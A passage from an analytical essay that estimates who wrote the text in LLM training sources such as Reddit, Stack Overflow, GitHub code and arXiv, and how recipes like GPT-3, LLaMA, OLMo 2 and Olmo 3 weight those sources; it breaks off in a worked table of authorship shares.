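If a classifier labels 59% of Reddit commenters as men and is right about 80% of men and 80% of women, the true share of men is 65%. If it is right about only 70% of each, the true share is about 73%. Researchers usually measure accuracy on people who stated their sex, and those people may be easier to classify because they may write more about their personal lives than others. The errors also depend on subject matter. A classifier that has learned that men write more about cars may label a woman who mostly discusses engine repair as a man.

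For these reasons, inferred traits are useful for roughly comparing groups of accounts but not for measuring precise shares. It would be hard to tell from them whether 55%, 65% or 75% of Reddit's commenters are men.

### Votes and moderators

Users vote posts and comments up or down, and as Machado and colleagues explain, those votes strongly influence how prominently each one appears. Upvotes also add to a user's reputation score, called karma, and some subreddits accept posts only from users with karma above a minimum. Volunteer moderators remove posts that break a subreddit's own rules.

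Voting can make a modest majority look nearly unanimous. In a hypothetical subreddit, 60% of members hold one view, 40% hold the opposite, and everyone posts equally often. Ten random members vote on each post, upvoting what they agree with and downvoting the rest. If a developer keeps only posts with at least three more upvotes than downvotes, a post needs at least seven upvotes out of ten. About 38% of the majority's posts would pass, but only about 5% of the minority's, so the majority's share of the text would rise from 60% to 91%.

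Real voters also reward jokes and helpful answers, so the effect is surely weaker than this on most subjects. It should be strongest in arguments about politics and religion, where people are most tempted to vote for comments they agree with. Karma minimums can add to it, because people who often lose such votes may no longer be able to post in some subreddits.

A dataset selected by votes, such as the web pages OpenAI collected for GPT-2, reflects the voters' judgement. People who never comment can still vote, so Pew's figures on Reddit users may be a better guide to this kind of dataset than a profile of commenters.

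A developer who takes every comment regardless of its score avoids selection by voters but not by moderators. How much the moderators' decisions shape the data depends partly on when the comments were collected. Pushshift, the archive that Machado and colleagues used, recorded this time for each comment. An archive that copies a comment within minutes may keep it even if a moderator deletes it an hour later, but it will also record the score before most people have voted.

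### Why an average for Reddit misleads

Subreddits differ so much that the average Reddit writer may be a poor guide to the writers in any particular dataset. Waller and Anderson's *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2020) measured these differences from patterns of participation, without reading what people wrote. Their method gives each subreddit a position in a mathematical space, so that subreddits with similar commenters are close together. They then drew a line from r/democrats to r/Conservative (the names of subreddits start with "r/") and measured how far along it the other subreddits fall. In simplified form, the partisan score of a subreddit with position $v$ is

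$$\text{score} = \frac{v \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad d = v_{\text{Conservative}} - v_{\text{democrats}}$$

A higher score means a subreddit's commenters are more like those of r/Conservative. Waller and Anderson used the same method to make a gender scale from r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, and an age scale from r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups.

They found subreddits ranging from the far left to the far right, so although Reddit's users lean Democratic on average, the site includes large amounts of text from communities that don't. They also found that Reddit became much more polarised around the 2016 US election, largely because new users arrived, not because existing users changed. The political mix of a Reddit dataset therefore depends on which years and subreddits it covers.

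These scores describe a community's associations. Waller and Anderson warn that a subreddit's position on the gender scale is not a direct measure of its members' gender. The same caution applies to the partisan scale, since some people join a political forum to argue with its regulars, and a subreddit about hunting may score as conservative even if nobody there discusses politics.

When a training recipe takes only some subreddits, figures for Reddit as a whole may not describe the text it uses. Suppose men write 80% of the text in one half of Reddit and 40% in the other half, so that they write 60% overall. A developer who wants technical discussions might take only the first half and get text that is 80% written by men, while another who wants advice about family life might take only the second and get 40%.

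Some developers and researchers have used the subreddit "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations, as a model of good text, while others have deliberately trained models on partisan subreddits. The people who write in these two kinds of forum may have little in common except that they use Reddit.

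## Who writes Stack Overflow answers, open-source code and arXiv papers

Roughly nine in ten of the programmers who write Stack Overflow answers and open-source code are men, as are a large majority of the researchers who write arXiv papers. There is much less evidence about what either group believes, and they have little reason to state their beliefs in most technical writing.

### Who answers Stack Overflow's surveys

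On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions, other programmers answer them, and readers vote on the answers. The person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. The company that runs the site surveys programmers every year, and its *2025 Developer Survey* (2025) received over 49,000 responses from 177 countries, but about 60% of them came from ten countries. The table compares some countries' shares of the responses with their shares of the world population, using United Nations estimates.

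| Country | Share of respondents, 2025 | Share of world population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.4% | 4.2% | 4.9 |
| Germany | 8.6% | 1.02% | 8.4 |
| India | 7.2% | 17.8% | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 0.84% | 6.9 |
| Netherlands | 2.5% | 0.22% | 11 |

India's ratio is low partly because it has fewer programmers per head. The software toolmaker JetBrains estimates in *Developer Ecosystem* that India has about 2.6 million of the world's nearly 20 million professional developers, or 13%. Measured against its share of the world's professional developers, India's ratio rises to 0.55. The true figure for professionals is probably a little lower, because 18% of the Indian respondents to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) were students, compared with 6% of the Americans.

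Programmers in China were only 0.9% of respondents in 2022, a ratio of about 0.05. The main site is in English, and China has large programming sites of its own.

The 2022 survey has the most detailed figures on age and education. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and about 67% had at least a bachelor's degree (Stack Overflow, 2022). Respondents are probably older now. In 2022, half had been coding for less than ten years, but in 2025 only about 35% had been coding for ten years or less.

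Stack Overflow last asked about gender in 2022, when 92% of respondents were men, 5% were women and 1.7% were non-binary, genderqueer or gender non-conforming. That gives women a representation ratio of about 0.10, well below the 0.28 for Wikipedia's editors. Among respondents learning to code, 8% were women. In 2023, the company dropped every demographic question except age and country.

Stack Overflow's survey may undercount women, as Wikipedia's surveys seem to. In *Women in the 2016 Stack Overflow Survey* (2017), Julia Silge, then a data scientist at the company, compared the survey with outside audience measurements. Those measurements suggested that about 10% of the site's readers were women, a higher share than in the survey. If women had answered the 2022 survey half as often as men, their true share would have been about 10% rather than the reported 5%.

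Other surveys give similar figures. JetBrains found that 91% of developers were men, according to DevClass' *JetBrains survey*. Among the 39,471 people who answered the 2022 State of JavaScript survey, 7% identified as women, non-binary or gender non-conforming, as its organiser reports in *A look at gender demographics in the developer community*. All three surveys relied on volunteers and could have missed the same women, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

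The surveys differ much more on geography. In State of CSS (2026), a survey of web developers, only 43 of the roughly 3,500 people who gave a country lived in India. That is 1.2%, compared with 7.2% in Stack Overflow's survey and 13% in JetBrains' estimate. The results of a developer survey depend heavily on where its organisers advertise.

### Who writes the answers

Stack Overflow (2025) recruits survey respondents mainly through its own site, newsletter and social media accounts, and acknowledges that highly engaged users were more likely to notice the invitation. Many respondents only read the site, which makes the survey less useful for describing people who write answers, even though it favors engaged users. The database consultant Brent Ozar notes in *Thoughts About Stack Overflow's Annual Developer Survey* that 76% of respondents had an account on the site in an earlier round with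 65,437 responses. The rest had almost certainly never posted an answer, and many account holders may not have either.

The people who answer are a smaller, more expert group. Users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the Reputation System and User Contributions on a Question Answering Website*, found that users with high reputations supplied most of Stack Overflow's answers, especially the good ones, while users with low reputations asked most of the questions. Nobody seems to have published a survey of the sex, age or country of high-reputation users specifically. If experience matters as much as it appears to, they are probably older than the average respondent.

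This concentration can change quickly. On a sister site about the blockchain platform Ethereum, users with at least 10,000 points wrote 53.5% of the accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The Ethereum site is small enough that a few people leaving could cause such a drop, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of any change on Stack Overflow.

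In early 2014, people posted more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 108,563 for November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 25,566 for December 2024. Techzine reports 3,862 for December 2025 and calls that a 78% fall in a year, which implies about 17,600 for the previous December, so the two sources must count differently. Either way, monthly questions have fallen by more than 95% since early 2014.

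The decline in Stack Overflow questions sped up in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025). Developers now use AI tools for much of what they once used the site for. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 70% of respondents looked for answers by asking an AI and 64% visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions.

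The remaining questions are harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort a random sample of questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. From before ChatGPT's release to three years after it, the share of basic questions fell from about 33% to about 7%, while the share of advanced questions rose from about 15% to about 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex, which supports the same conclusion.

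Many occasional answerers also stopped answering. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) followed a sample that included users who mostly asked questions but sometimes answered them. Of those who had answered before ChatGPT's release, 4,506 stopped and 2,802 continued. Only 611 people started answering after the release. Those who continued had written an average of 2.77 answers each before the release, compared with 1.83 for those who stopped. Some would have stopped anyway, since people stop using any website over time.

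These recent changes matter little so far for a model trained on the whole archive. At December 2025's rate, it would take more than four years to collect as many questions as people asked in one month of early 2014. Most of the text therefore comes from the site's busiest years, and a survey of today's users only loosely describes the people who wrote it. The newer text should be mostly human because Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT came out, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that moderators enforced the ban imperfectly.

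### Who writes open-source code

Open-source code is software that its authors allow anyone to read, change and reuse. Much of it is hosted on GitHub. For its *Open Source Survey* (2017), GitHub surveyed randomly chosen visitors to more than 3,800 open-source projects. About 5,500 people responded, along with 500 from communities that work outside GitHub. Of the respondents, 95% were men, 3% women and 1% non-binary.

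The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, reported a much higher share of women, 14%, in *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Open Source* (2021). This doesn't show that women's share quadrupled in four years, because the Linux Foundation's survey did not sample visitors at random as GitHub's did, and its subject, diversity, may have attracted more women. Neither survey measured who wrote the code, because both included people who use open-source software but contribute little to it.

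Researchers can also estimate women's share from programmers' names, because the software records a name with each commit, or saved change to a project. Zacchiroli (2021), in *Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions*, guessed the sex of contributors from the names on 1.6 billion commits made over 50 years. Women's share of commits was low throughout but rose steadily over the long term, to roughly a tenth by the end. This method measures authorship more directly than a survey does, since it counts contributions and doesn't depend on people answering a questionnaire. But it may miss women who use pseudonyms or initials, and it counts every commit equally, whether the change is one character or thousands of lines.

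Rossi and Zacchiroli (2022), in *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*, estimated where contributors lived from their names, email addresses and time zones. North Americans dominated early open-source development, Europeans joined them later, and contributions have since become steadily more geographically diverse. GitHub's 2025 *Octoverse* report shows the same trend among new users. More than 36 million people joined the site in a year, including over 5 million in India.

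That is about 14% of new accounts, close to India's share of the world's population. But accounts are a poor measure of authorship, because someone who joins GitHub for a university course and uploads one exercise counts as much as someone who wrote a program that millions of companies use. New accounts also don't show who wrote the code that was already there.

Copying makes a few authors far more prominent than others, because programmers often include other people's files in their own projects. Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, examined more than 400 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found only about 85 million distinct files. A model developer who removes exact duplicates counts the author of a copied file only once, which makes the training text more representative of the people who write code.

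Nobody seems to have measured the demographics of the people who wrote the most copied files. Popular libraries are often old, so these people may resemble the North American and European programmers of earlier decades more than today's new users. This is a guess based on the libraries' age, and a survey of maintainers could settle it.

Companies pay for a good deal of open-source work. In the *2017 Linux Kernel Development Report*, Corbet and Kroah-Hartman reported that developers known to be unpaid made only about 8% of recent changes to the core of the Linux operating system. Other projects depend much more on volunteers. The web framework Django has three funded staff, called Fellows, who keep routine work moving, but otherwise relies on volunteers, according to the Django Software Foundation's *Django Developers Survey 2026*.

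When a company pays for code, its priorities help determine which features engineers write and how they document them. The company's influence on moral or political values is harder to see. An engineer who writes network drivers for a chip manufacturer has little opportunity to express their own or the company's views on taxation.

Authorship is also harder to determine for newer code, because a commit may carry a programmer's name even if a model wrote every line of it. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 73% of people who use AI coding tools used them every day, and their main use was generating code in areas they already knew.

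### Who writes arXiv papers

Researchers use arXiv to share papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. It began in 1991 as a service for physicists and later added mathematics, computer science and other fields. Computer science now accounts for more new papers than any other field.

arXiv authors are hard to count by country because arXiv doesn't require them to enter an affiliation in its records. Researchers have to extract affiliations from the papers or infer them from email addresses. Worldwide figures on scientific publishing give a rough idea of who might be writing. The US National Science Foundation's *Publications Output* (2023) attributes 27% of the world's science and engineering papers in 2022 to authors in China, 14% to the United States, and 6% to India.

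The corresponding representation ratios are about 1.5 for China, 3.3 for the United States and 0.3 for India. These figures include medicine and many other fields that are rare on arXiv, so they don't show exactly how arXiv's authors are distributed by country. But they suggest that China, which is almost absent from Stack Overflow's surveys, has a large share of research authors.

Estimates of women's share again rely on inferring sex from names. Holman, Stuart-Fox and Hauser (2018), in *The Gender Gap in Science*, did this for 36 million authors from arXiv and the medical database PubMed. Physics, mathematics and computer science had some of the largest gaps in favour of men. The gap was wider in the author positions that usually go to senior researchers.

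Researchers estimate authors' gender by looking up each first name in a database that records how often men and women have it. This works well for "Maria" but badly for many Chinese names, because different names written in different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet. It doesn't work for initials. Researchers usually discard uncertain names, so the result describes only the authors whose names were easy to classify.

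Suppose the method classifies 70% of authors by gender, and 20% of those are women. Women's true share would be 14% if every unclassified author were a man and 44% if every one were a woman. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but because many authors are in China, there are too many uncertain names to ignore.

The number of authors listed on a paper can also differ from the number of people who wrote it. In 2015, two teams of particle physicists jointly published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. The list of names and institutions took up most of its 33 pages. A small group presumably drafted the text, but in an analysis that gives every author equal credit, this paper would count more than a thousand mathematics papers with two authors each.

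### What these groups believe

In Evans Data's *Developers and Politics*, 42% of American developers identified with the Democratic Party and 27% with the Republican Party. Democrats were about 61% of those who chose one of the two parties, close to their share among American Reddit users. Evans Data is a market research firm that surveyed its own panel of developers, and its public summary gives no sample size, so the result is plausible but shouldn't carry much weight on its own. It also covers only Americans, who are about a fifth of Stack Overflow's survey respondents.

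Developers can support a party and still disagree with the businesses usually allied with it. In the same survey, 81% of developers agreed that big technology companies have too much political power, even though the technology industry employs them.

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, respondents ranked security or privacy concerns first among reasons to reject a technology and price second. Ethical concerns came seventh, just ahead of a missing or poor programming interface. Respondents to an older JetBrains survey were also "really concerned about private data collection" (JetBrains' *Lifestyle and Fun*). Privacy is the clearest professional value in these results, but programmers might worry about it because they believe in civil liberties or because data leaks are expensive.

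Developers' opinions of AI vary a lot between surveys. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 62% of respondents had a favourable view of AI tools and about 22% an unfavourable one. Among the 5,463 developers in Devographics' *State of Devs 2026*, 49% felt positive about AI and 42% negative. The first question was about tools at work and the second about AI in general, but a gap this large is still a good reason to distrust any single survey of what developers think.

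Open-source contributors' motives are better documented than their politics. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, surveyed 242 contributors and compared their answers with research from the early 2000s. Enjoyment and learning were still important, and social motives such as helping others had become more important. Experienced contributors' motives often became more altruistic over time. People who write software for others without charge may well be unusually generous with their knowledge, but both socialists and libertarians can have reasons to do so.

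The values of the people who write Stack Overflow answers are largely unknown. No survey seems to have asked them the World Values Survey questions or separated their political views from those of readers. The same is true of the programmers who wrote the most copied open-source code. Researchers have rough demographics for both groups and must guess at their values.

**Scientists' politics and religion.** In 2009, the Pew Research Center surveyed 2,533 members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society. Including those who leaned towards a party, 81% were Democrats and 12% were Republicans, compared with 52% and 35% of the American public. A third of the scientists believed in God, compared with 83% of the public.

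Political donations show a similar lean. Kaurov, Cologna and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in American Scientists' Political Donations*, found that less than 10% of scientists' donations to federal candidates and parties in recent years went to Republicans, whereas the split was much more even before 2000. Donors are a politically active minority, so their donations probably exaggerate the lean among scientists generally, but Pew's survey isn't limited to donors and its result is also very lopsided.

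These figures shouldn't be applied to arXiv, because many members of the association work in biology or medicine, and most of the world's research papers come from outside the United States. In some places, scientists are also more likely than the general population to identify as religious. Ecklund, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Religion among Scientists in International Context*, surveyed biologists and physicists in eight regions. In Hong Kong, 39% of the scientists identified as religious, compared with 20% of the population. In Taiwan, the figures were 54% and 44%.

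American authors on arXiv probably lean strongly Democratic. Authors in other countries may hold quite different views, and "Democratic" has no clear meaning for a mathematician in Beijing.

### What values technical text can carry

Programs and proofs rarely state opinions, so even if the people who write them all shared the same politics, little of it would appear in the text. Studies that sort training documents by political leaning therefore tend to leave out code and mathematics.

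Code can contain assumptions about people, though. A programmer who writes a registration form may allow only two answers for sex, require both a first name and a surname, or reject an address without a postcode. Each choice suits some users better than others, and a model trained on thousands of programs with the same choice may reproduce it. Programmers' backgrounds more plausibly affect a model's behaviour this way than through party politics, but the effect would appear in the code the model writes and probably not in its answers to survey questions.

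The prose around code has more room for opinions than the code itself. Some open-source licences, which set out what others may do with a program, include arguments for a political idea. In the introduction to the GNU General Public License, "free" refers to "freedom, not price", and programmers have copied that text into a vast number of projects. AI developers who filter out licences and other boilerplate before training remove most of those copies. Political protest within code is rare, but in 2022 the developer of a widely used JavaScript package added code that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus, in protest against the invasion of Ukraine.

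People argue more openly in issue threads, where users report faults and request changes. Miller, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *"Did You Miss My Comment or What?"*, studied 100 toxic discussions on GitHub and found many entitled demands and insults, often from users frustrated with the software. A model could learn something from such threads about how to treat volunteers. But issue threads are usually about the software, and a dataset of only code files leaves them out.

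Stack Overflow answers combine code with many judgements, such as that one method is safer or that another is bad practice. The site discourages greetings and thanks, so editors often delete them. Models trained on this text may therefore learn a brisk manner and a respect for working examples more readily than any view of society.

Research papers can state values without mentioning politics. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined what 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences presented as good. The papers most often praised qualities such as performance, efficiency, generality and novelty. Only 15% connected their project to a social need, and 1% discussed possible harms. Because the study examined the text itself, it is more useful here than any survey of researchers. But the most cited papers may differ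 from ordinary ones, and the study covered a single field.

Papers about society have the most scope for ordinary moral and political claims. arXiv's "Computers and Society" category includes papers on surveillance, discrimination and regulation. Position papers, which argue for a point of view, are another likely source. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting position papers and review articles that had not already passed peer review, so some of the site's most openly opinionated writing will be scarcer in future training data.

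## How much weight training mixtures give these sources

Language model developers used to repeat Wikipedia at least as often as any other source. Olmo 3's developers took only 0.04% of its pretraining mixture from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and left out more than a third of those sites' pages. They repeated code and mathematics instead.

### Early recipes

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from five sources. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the company sampled the sources it considered higher quality more often, and accepted that the model would learn some texts a little too closely. The table compares GPT-3's mixture with those of *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset of 22 sources, and Meta's first Llama model, described in *LLaMA* (2023). Each cell gives a source's share of the mixture, then the number of passes training made through that source.

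| Source | GPT-3 | The Pile | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3%; 3.4 passes | 1.5%; 3.0 passes | 4.5%; about 2 passes |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 22%; 2.9 passes | 10.0%; 2.0 passes | – |
| arXiv | – | 9.0%; 2.0 passes | 2.5%; 1.06 passes |
| GitHub code | – | 7.6%; 1.0 pass | 4.5%; no more than 1 pass |

A dash means that the recipe had no separate entry for that source.

In GPT-3's training mixture, pages linked from Reddit had a 22% share, about seven times Wikipedia's. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes this collection as an extended version of GPT-2's, with links up to October 2018, so its share also reflects Reddit's voters more than its writers. OpenAI's figures are only approximate, since 22% of 300 billion tokens would be 3.5 passes through the collection's 19 billion tokens, but OpenAI reports 2.9.

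*Dolma* (2024), which describes a later open dataset, lists LLaMA's full mixture. Besides the sources in the table, the mixture contained 82% web pages, 4.5% books and 2.0% Stack Exchange, the network of question sites that includes Stack Overflow. The 4.5% for Wikipedia, which looks like a high point, covers 20 languages. Two passes through the English edition alone would have been about 0.5% of LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens.

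### OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI gave Wikipedia much less weight when it pretrained OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mixture of 3.9 trillion tokens, of which 95.2% are web pages, 2.1% GitHub code, 0.5% arXiv papers and 0.1% Wikipedia and Wikibooks. The institute added no extra copies of any source. One of the smaller models trained on the whole collection once and the largest about 1.6 times, which left the proportions unchanged.

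Reddit had no entry in the mixture, which came from an earlier model, OLMoE. OLMoE's developers had tried adding Reddit text and found no consistent improvement on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's abilities. They say in *OLMoE* (2024) that they had no strong intuition about why. Reddit was left out because of these test scores, not because of its writers' opinions.

Wikipedia got far more weight in midtraining than in pretraining. Walsh and colleagues prepared midtraining mixtures of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 7.1%, 3.6% and 4.9% of them, respectively. The largest mixture contains four copies of this data. Stack Exchange makes up between 1.7% and 2.5% of the mixtures, also with up to four copies. But midtraining was short, so 7.1% of the smallest mixture is only about 3.6 billion tokens, roughly as many as Wikipedia supplied in pretraining.

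Users' votes and stars helped determine which posts and code OLMo 2 was trained on. Walsh and colleagues kept a Stack Exchange question only if it had an accepted answer and at least three votes, and an answer only if it had at least five votes. They also dropped code from GitHub projects with fewer than two stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. A small group of experienced users writes most of the good answers on Stack Overflow, so the vote minimums probably gave that group an even larger share of the text.

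### What Olmo 3 repeats

Ettinger and colleagues published the size of every Olmo 3 source before and after mixing, so readers can calculate the upsampling factors. The token counts below are in billions.

| Source | Pool | Mixture | Upsampling factor | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 0.55 | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 0.83 | 13.6% |
| GitHub code | 137 | 409 | 3.0 | 6.89% |
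| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 4.5 | 2.56% |
| arXiv | 21.4 | 50.8 | 2.4 | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.68 | 0.04% |
| Total | 9,310 | 5,930 | 0.64 | 100% |

The pool was larger than the mixture, so a factor below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the developers had a low opinion of a source. If they had sampled everything evenly, every factor would have been 0.64, so Wikipedia's 0.68 is close to neutral. They sampled GitHub code at nearly five times the neutral rate and mathematical web pages at seven times.

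Wikipedia's share fell from 3% in GPT-3 to 0.04% in Olmo 3, mostly because the rest of the mixture grew. English Wikipedia still supplies only a few billion tokens, while Olmo 3's mixture is 20 times as large as GPT-3's. Even with 3.4 passes, as in GPT-3, Wikipedia would make up only about 0.2% of Olmo 3's mixture. The remaining factor of five comes from not repeating it.

Ettinger and colleagues prefer to keep valuable but small sources for midtraining because such a source "may not be impactful in pretraining." They excluded Wikipedia's text from pretraining for this reason, not because its quality was poor.

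Olmo 3 came out in late 2025, but its Wikipedia text dates from March 2023 and its arXiv papers from no later than April 2023. Later changes by editors or researchers could reach the pretraining mixture only through the web pages and PDFs, which run to the end of 2024.

The developers also sorted the web pages into 24 topics and gave science, mathematics, technology and software development much more weight than they had in the pool. Programmers and scientists therefore probably gained representation from the web pages as well as from the code and the papers. No one has counted who wrote the pages on each topic, though, and a page about software may be an advertisement.

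Stack Exchange had its own entry in OLMo 2's midtraining mixture but has none in either of Olmo 3's first two stages. Stack Overflow's answers presumably reach Olmo 3 mainly as ordinary web pages.

### What survives when a model rewrites the text

Olmo 3's midtraining uses Reddit and Wikipedia again, this time as questions and answers. Those made from Reddit threads make up 5.9% of the 100-billion-token mixture, and those made from Wikipedia passages make up 3.0%. GitHub code makes up 10%, and Python code that a model rewrote makes up another 10%. Ettinger and colleagues label 57.5% of the mixture as synthetic, although some of that consists of older datasets that people helped to write.

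For the Reddit questions, the developers chose subreddits on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini then rewrote the threads in one of seven formats. The results average 58 tokens each, which leaves little room for an argument, a joke or an insult.

Suppose a commenter in a history forum writes that an empire collapsed because of high taxes, and adds that today's politicians are just as foolish. A multiple-choice question based on this comment would keep the subject and probably the claim about taxes, but would drop the remark about politicians. It might also make the claim look more certain, because "high taxes" would be the correct answer, whereas other people in the thread could disagree.

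So rewriting removes an author's tone much more reliably than it removes an author's beliefs about facts. It also gives the rewriting model some influence, because that model selects which claim to turn into a question and which answers count as wrong. A model that OpenAI had already post-trained generated the Reddit questions, and one of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba generated the Wikipedia questions.

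In the GitHub portion, the developers rearranged pieces of half the files to teach the model to fill gaps, but they kept the programmers' own words. For the rewritten Python, a Qwen model changed each program to follow a style guide, then tried to make it more efficient. A programmer's variable names and comments may not survive this, but a registration form that accepts only two answers for sex could easily come through unchanged, since neither step calls for changing it.

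Ettinger and colleagues judged the rewritten text by benchmark scores. In a short trial, replacing half of the web text with the Reddit questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by about three points. Researchers could test whether opinions survive the rewriting by training one small model on the original threads and another on the questions made from them, then giving both the same survey. This would take much less compute than training Olmo 3.

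### How developers choose the weights

Developers once set most weights by judgement. For its 2021 model Gopher, DeepMind fixed Wikipedia at 2% of the mixture, enough for one full pass. It fixed GitHub at 3% because it wanted the model to train on some code but mostly text. It then tried seven combinations of weights for the other sources on four collections of test text, including one of Wikipedia articles, and kept the combination that did well on all four (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

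Olmo 3's developers automated much of this work. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Train many small models, each on a different random mixture, and test them all.
2. Use the results to estimate how the share of each source affects each test score.
3. Calculate the mixture with the best predicted average score.

Each small model has 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trains on 3 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues recommend training at least $3(m+1)$ small models for $m$ sources or topics, or 75 for 24 web topics. To check that small models are a fair guide to larger ones, they trained both on the same mixtures and compared how the mixtures ranked. The rankings from 30-million-parameter and billion-parameter models had a correlation of about 0.90. When the small models had 1 million parameters, the correlation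 fell to 0.73.

The score for each test is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower is better. If $p$ is the list of shares in a mixture, the predicted score on test $i$ is

$$\hat f_i(p)=c_i+\exp(A_i^{\top}p)$$

The numbers in $A_i$ describe how much each source helps or hurts on that test, and $c_i$ is the part of the error that no mixture removes. The final step then looks for the shares that minimise

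$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f_i(p)+\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad p_j\le\frac{kN_j}{R}$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the mixture moves away from $p_0$, the natural proportions of the pool. Chen and colleagues added it because the predictions contain errors, and the mixture with the best predicted score did worse in practice than one slightly closer to $p_0$. The condition on the right limits a source with $N_j$ tokens to at most $k$ appearances in a training run of $R$ tokens.

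That limit keeps a small source's share low, however much the source helps. With $k=4$, Wikipedia could make up at most 0.25% of Olmo 3's mixture, while GitHub code could reach 9.2%. The limit also protects some writers' share. When Chen and colleagues relaxed it in an experiment with web topics, the share of software development rose steadily and the share of literature fell, because a shortage of pages about software had left more room for literature.

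No step in this procedure measures values. Chen and colleagues used 52 tests of mathematics, code and commonsense question answering. A source full of contempt for some group would lose no weight at this stage if it helped the small models predict the right answers, although earlier filters might have removed it. The closest thing to a test of values in Olmo 3's suite is probably Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Models score points by matching its answer key, so at most the test favours text that reflects the views of whoever wrote the key.

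The choice of tests still affects whose text the model learns from. Ettinger and colleagues ran the procedure separately for question answering, mathematics and code, and got a different mixture each time. A company that cares mainly about programming will therefore tend to give programmers' text more weight, without anyone deciding that programmers' views should count for more. *Olmix* also compares six earlier methods, which use from 4 to 512 trial runs and several kinds of statistical model. All six choose weights by predicted performance, and none limits repetition.

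### Other open recipes and closed laboratories

OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both come from the Allen Institute, so their move towards code could partly reflect the institute's own preferences. Ettinger and colleagues write that their mixture uses largely the same types of sources as other open recipes, including the one for SmolLM3, a 2025 model from the company Hugging Face. This makes it less likely that the institute is unusual, but two recipes can use the same sources in very different proportions.

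The Pile went offline after criticism that it included copyrighted books, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Its replacement, described in *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), is an 8-terabyte collection limited to text in the public domain or under open licences. Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and much open-source code have such licences, while most newspapers and personal blogs do not. A rule about copyright could therefore increase the influence of people who contribute to openly licensed sources, even if the developers had no wish to favour them.

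Most companies disclose much less. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that proprietary models are the least transparent and that few projects release everything. Open-weight models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 are in between. Anyone can download and run them, but the companies have not released the training data, so outsiders cannot calculate upsampling factors like those above.

Outsiders have tried to infer undisclosed training mixtures from tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer gets its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. The order of the joins is often public. If pieces typical of program code come early, for instance, the sample probably contained a lot of code. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that the data behind GPT-3.5 was 62.6% code, 27.3% web text, 6.8%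 books and 0.2% academic articles. It estimates that text in languages other than English made up 39.0% of the data for GPT-4o, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5.

These estimates describe the sample used to train the tokenizer, which can be very different from the mixture used to train the model. Walsh and colleagues took OLMo 2's vocabulary from the tokenizer that OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so applying the same method to OLMo 2 would also give an estimate of 62.6% code, when the true figure for its pretraining is 2.1%. OpenAI also used one tokenizer for GPT-2 and GPT-3, although it trained them on different mixtures. The estimates are reasonable evidence that OpenAI had collected a lot of code by the time of GPT-3.5, but they should not be used as weights in the authorship formula.

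### A worked estimate

With Olmo 3's published weights, it is possible to estimate how much each source changes the makeup of the authors. If group $g$ wrote a share $a_{gs}$ of source $s$ and a share $b_g$ of everything else, the authorship formula becomes

$$T_g=b_g+w_s\,(a_{gs}-b_g)$$

The second term is the source's effect on the total. The table applies it to men's share of authorship, using an assumed 60% for the web pages and rough figures for the other sources. The figure for academic PDFs is a guess.

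| Source | Share of mixture | Assumed share by men | Effect on men's total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 6.89% | 90% | 2.1 points |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 70% | 1.4 points |
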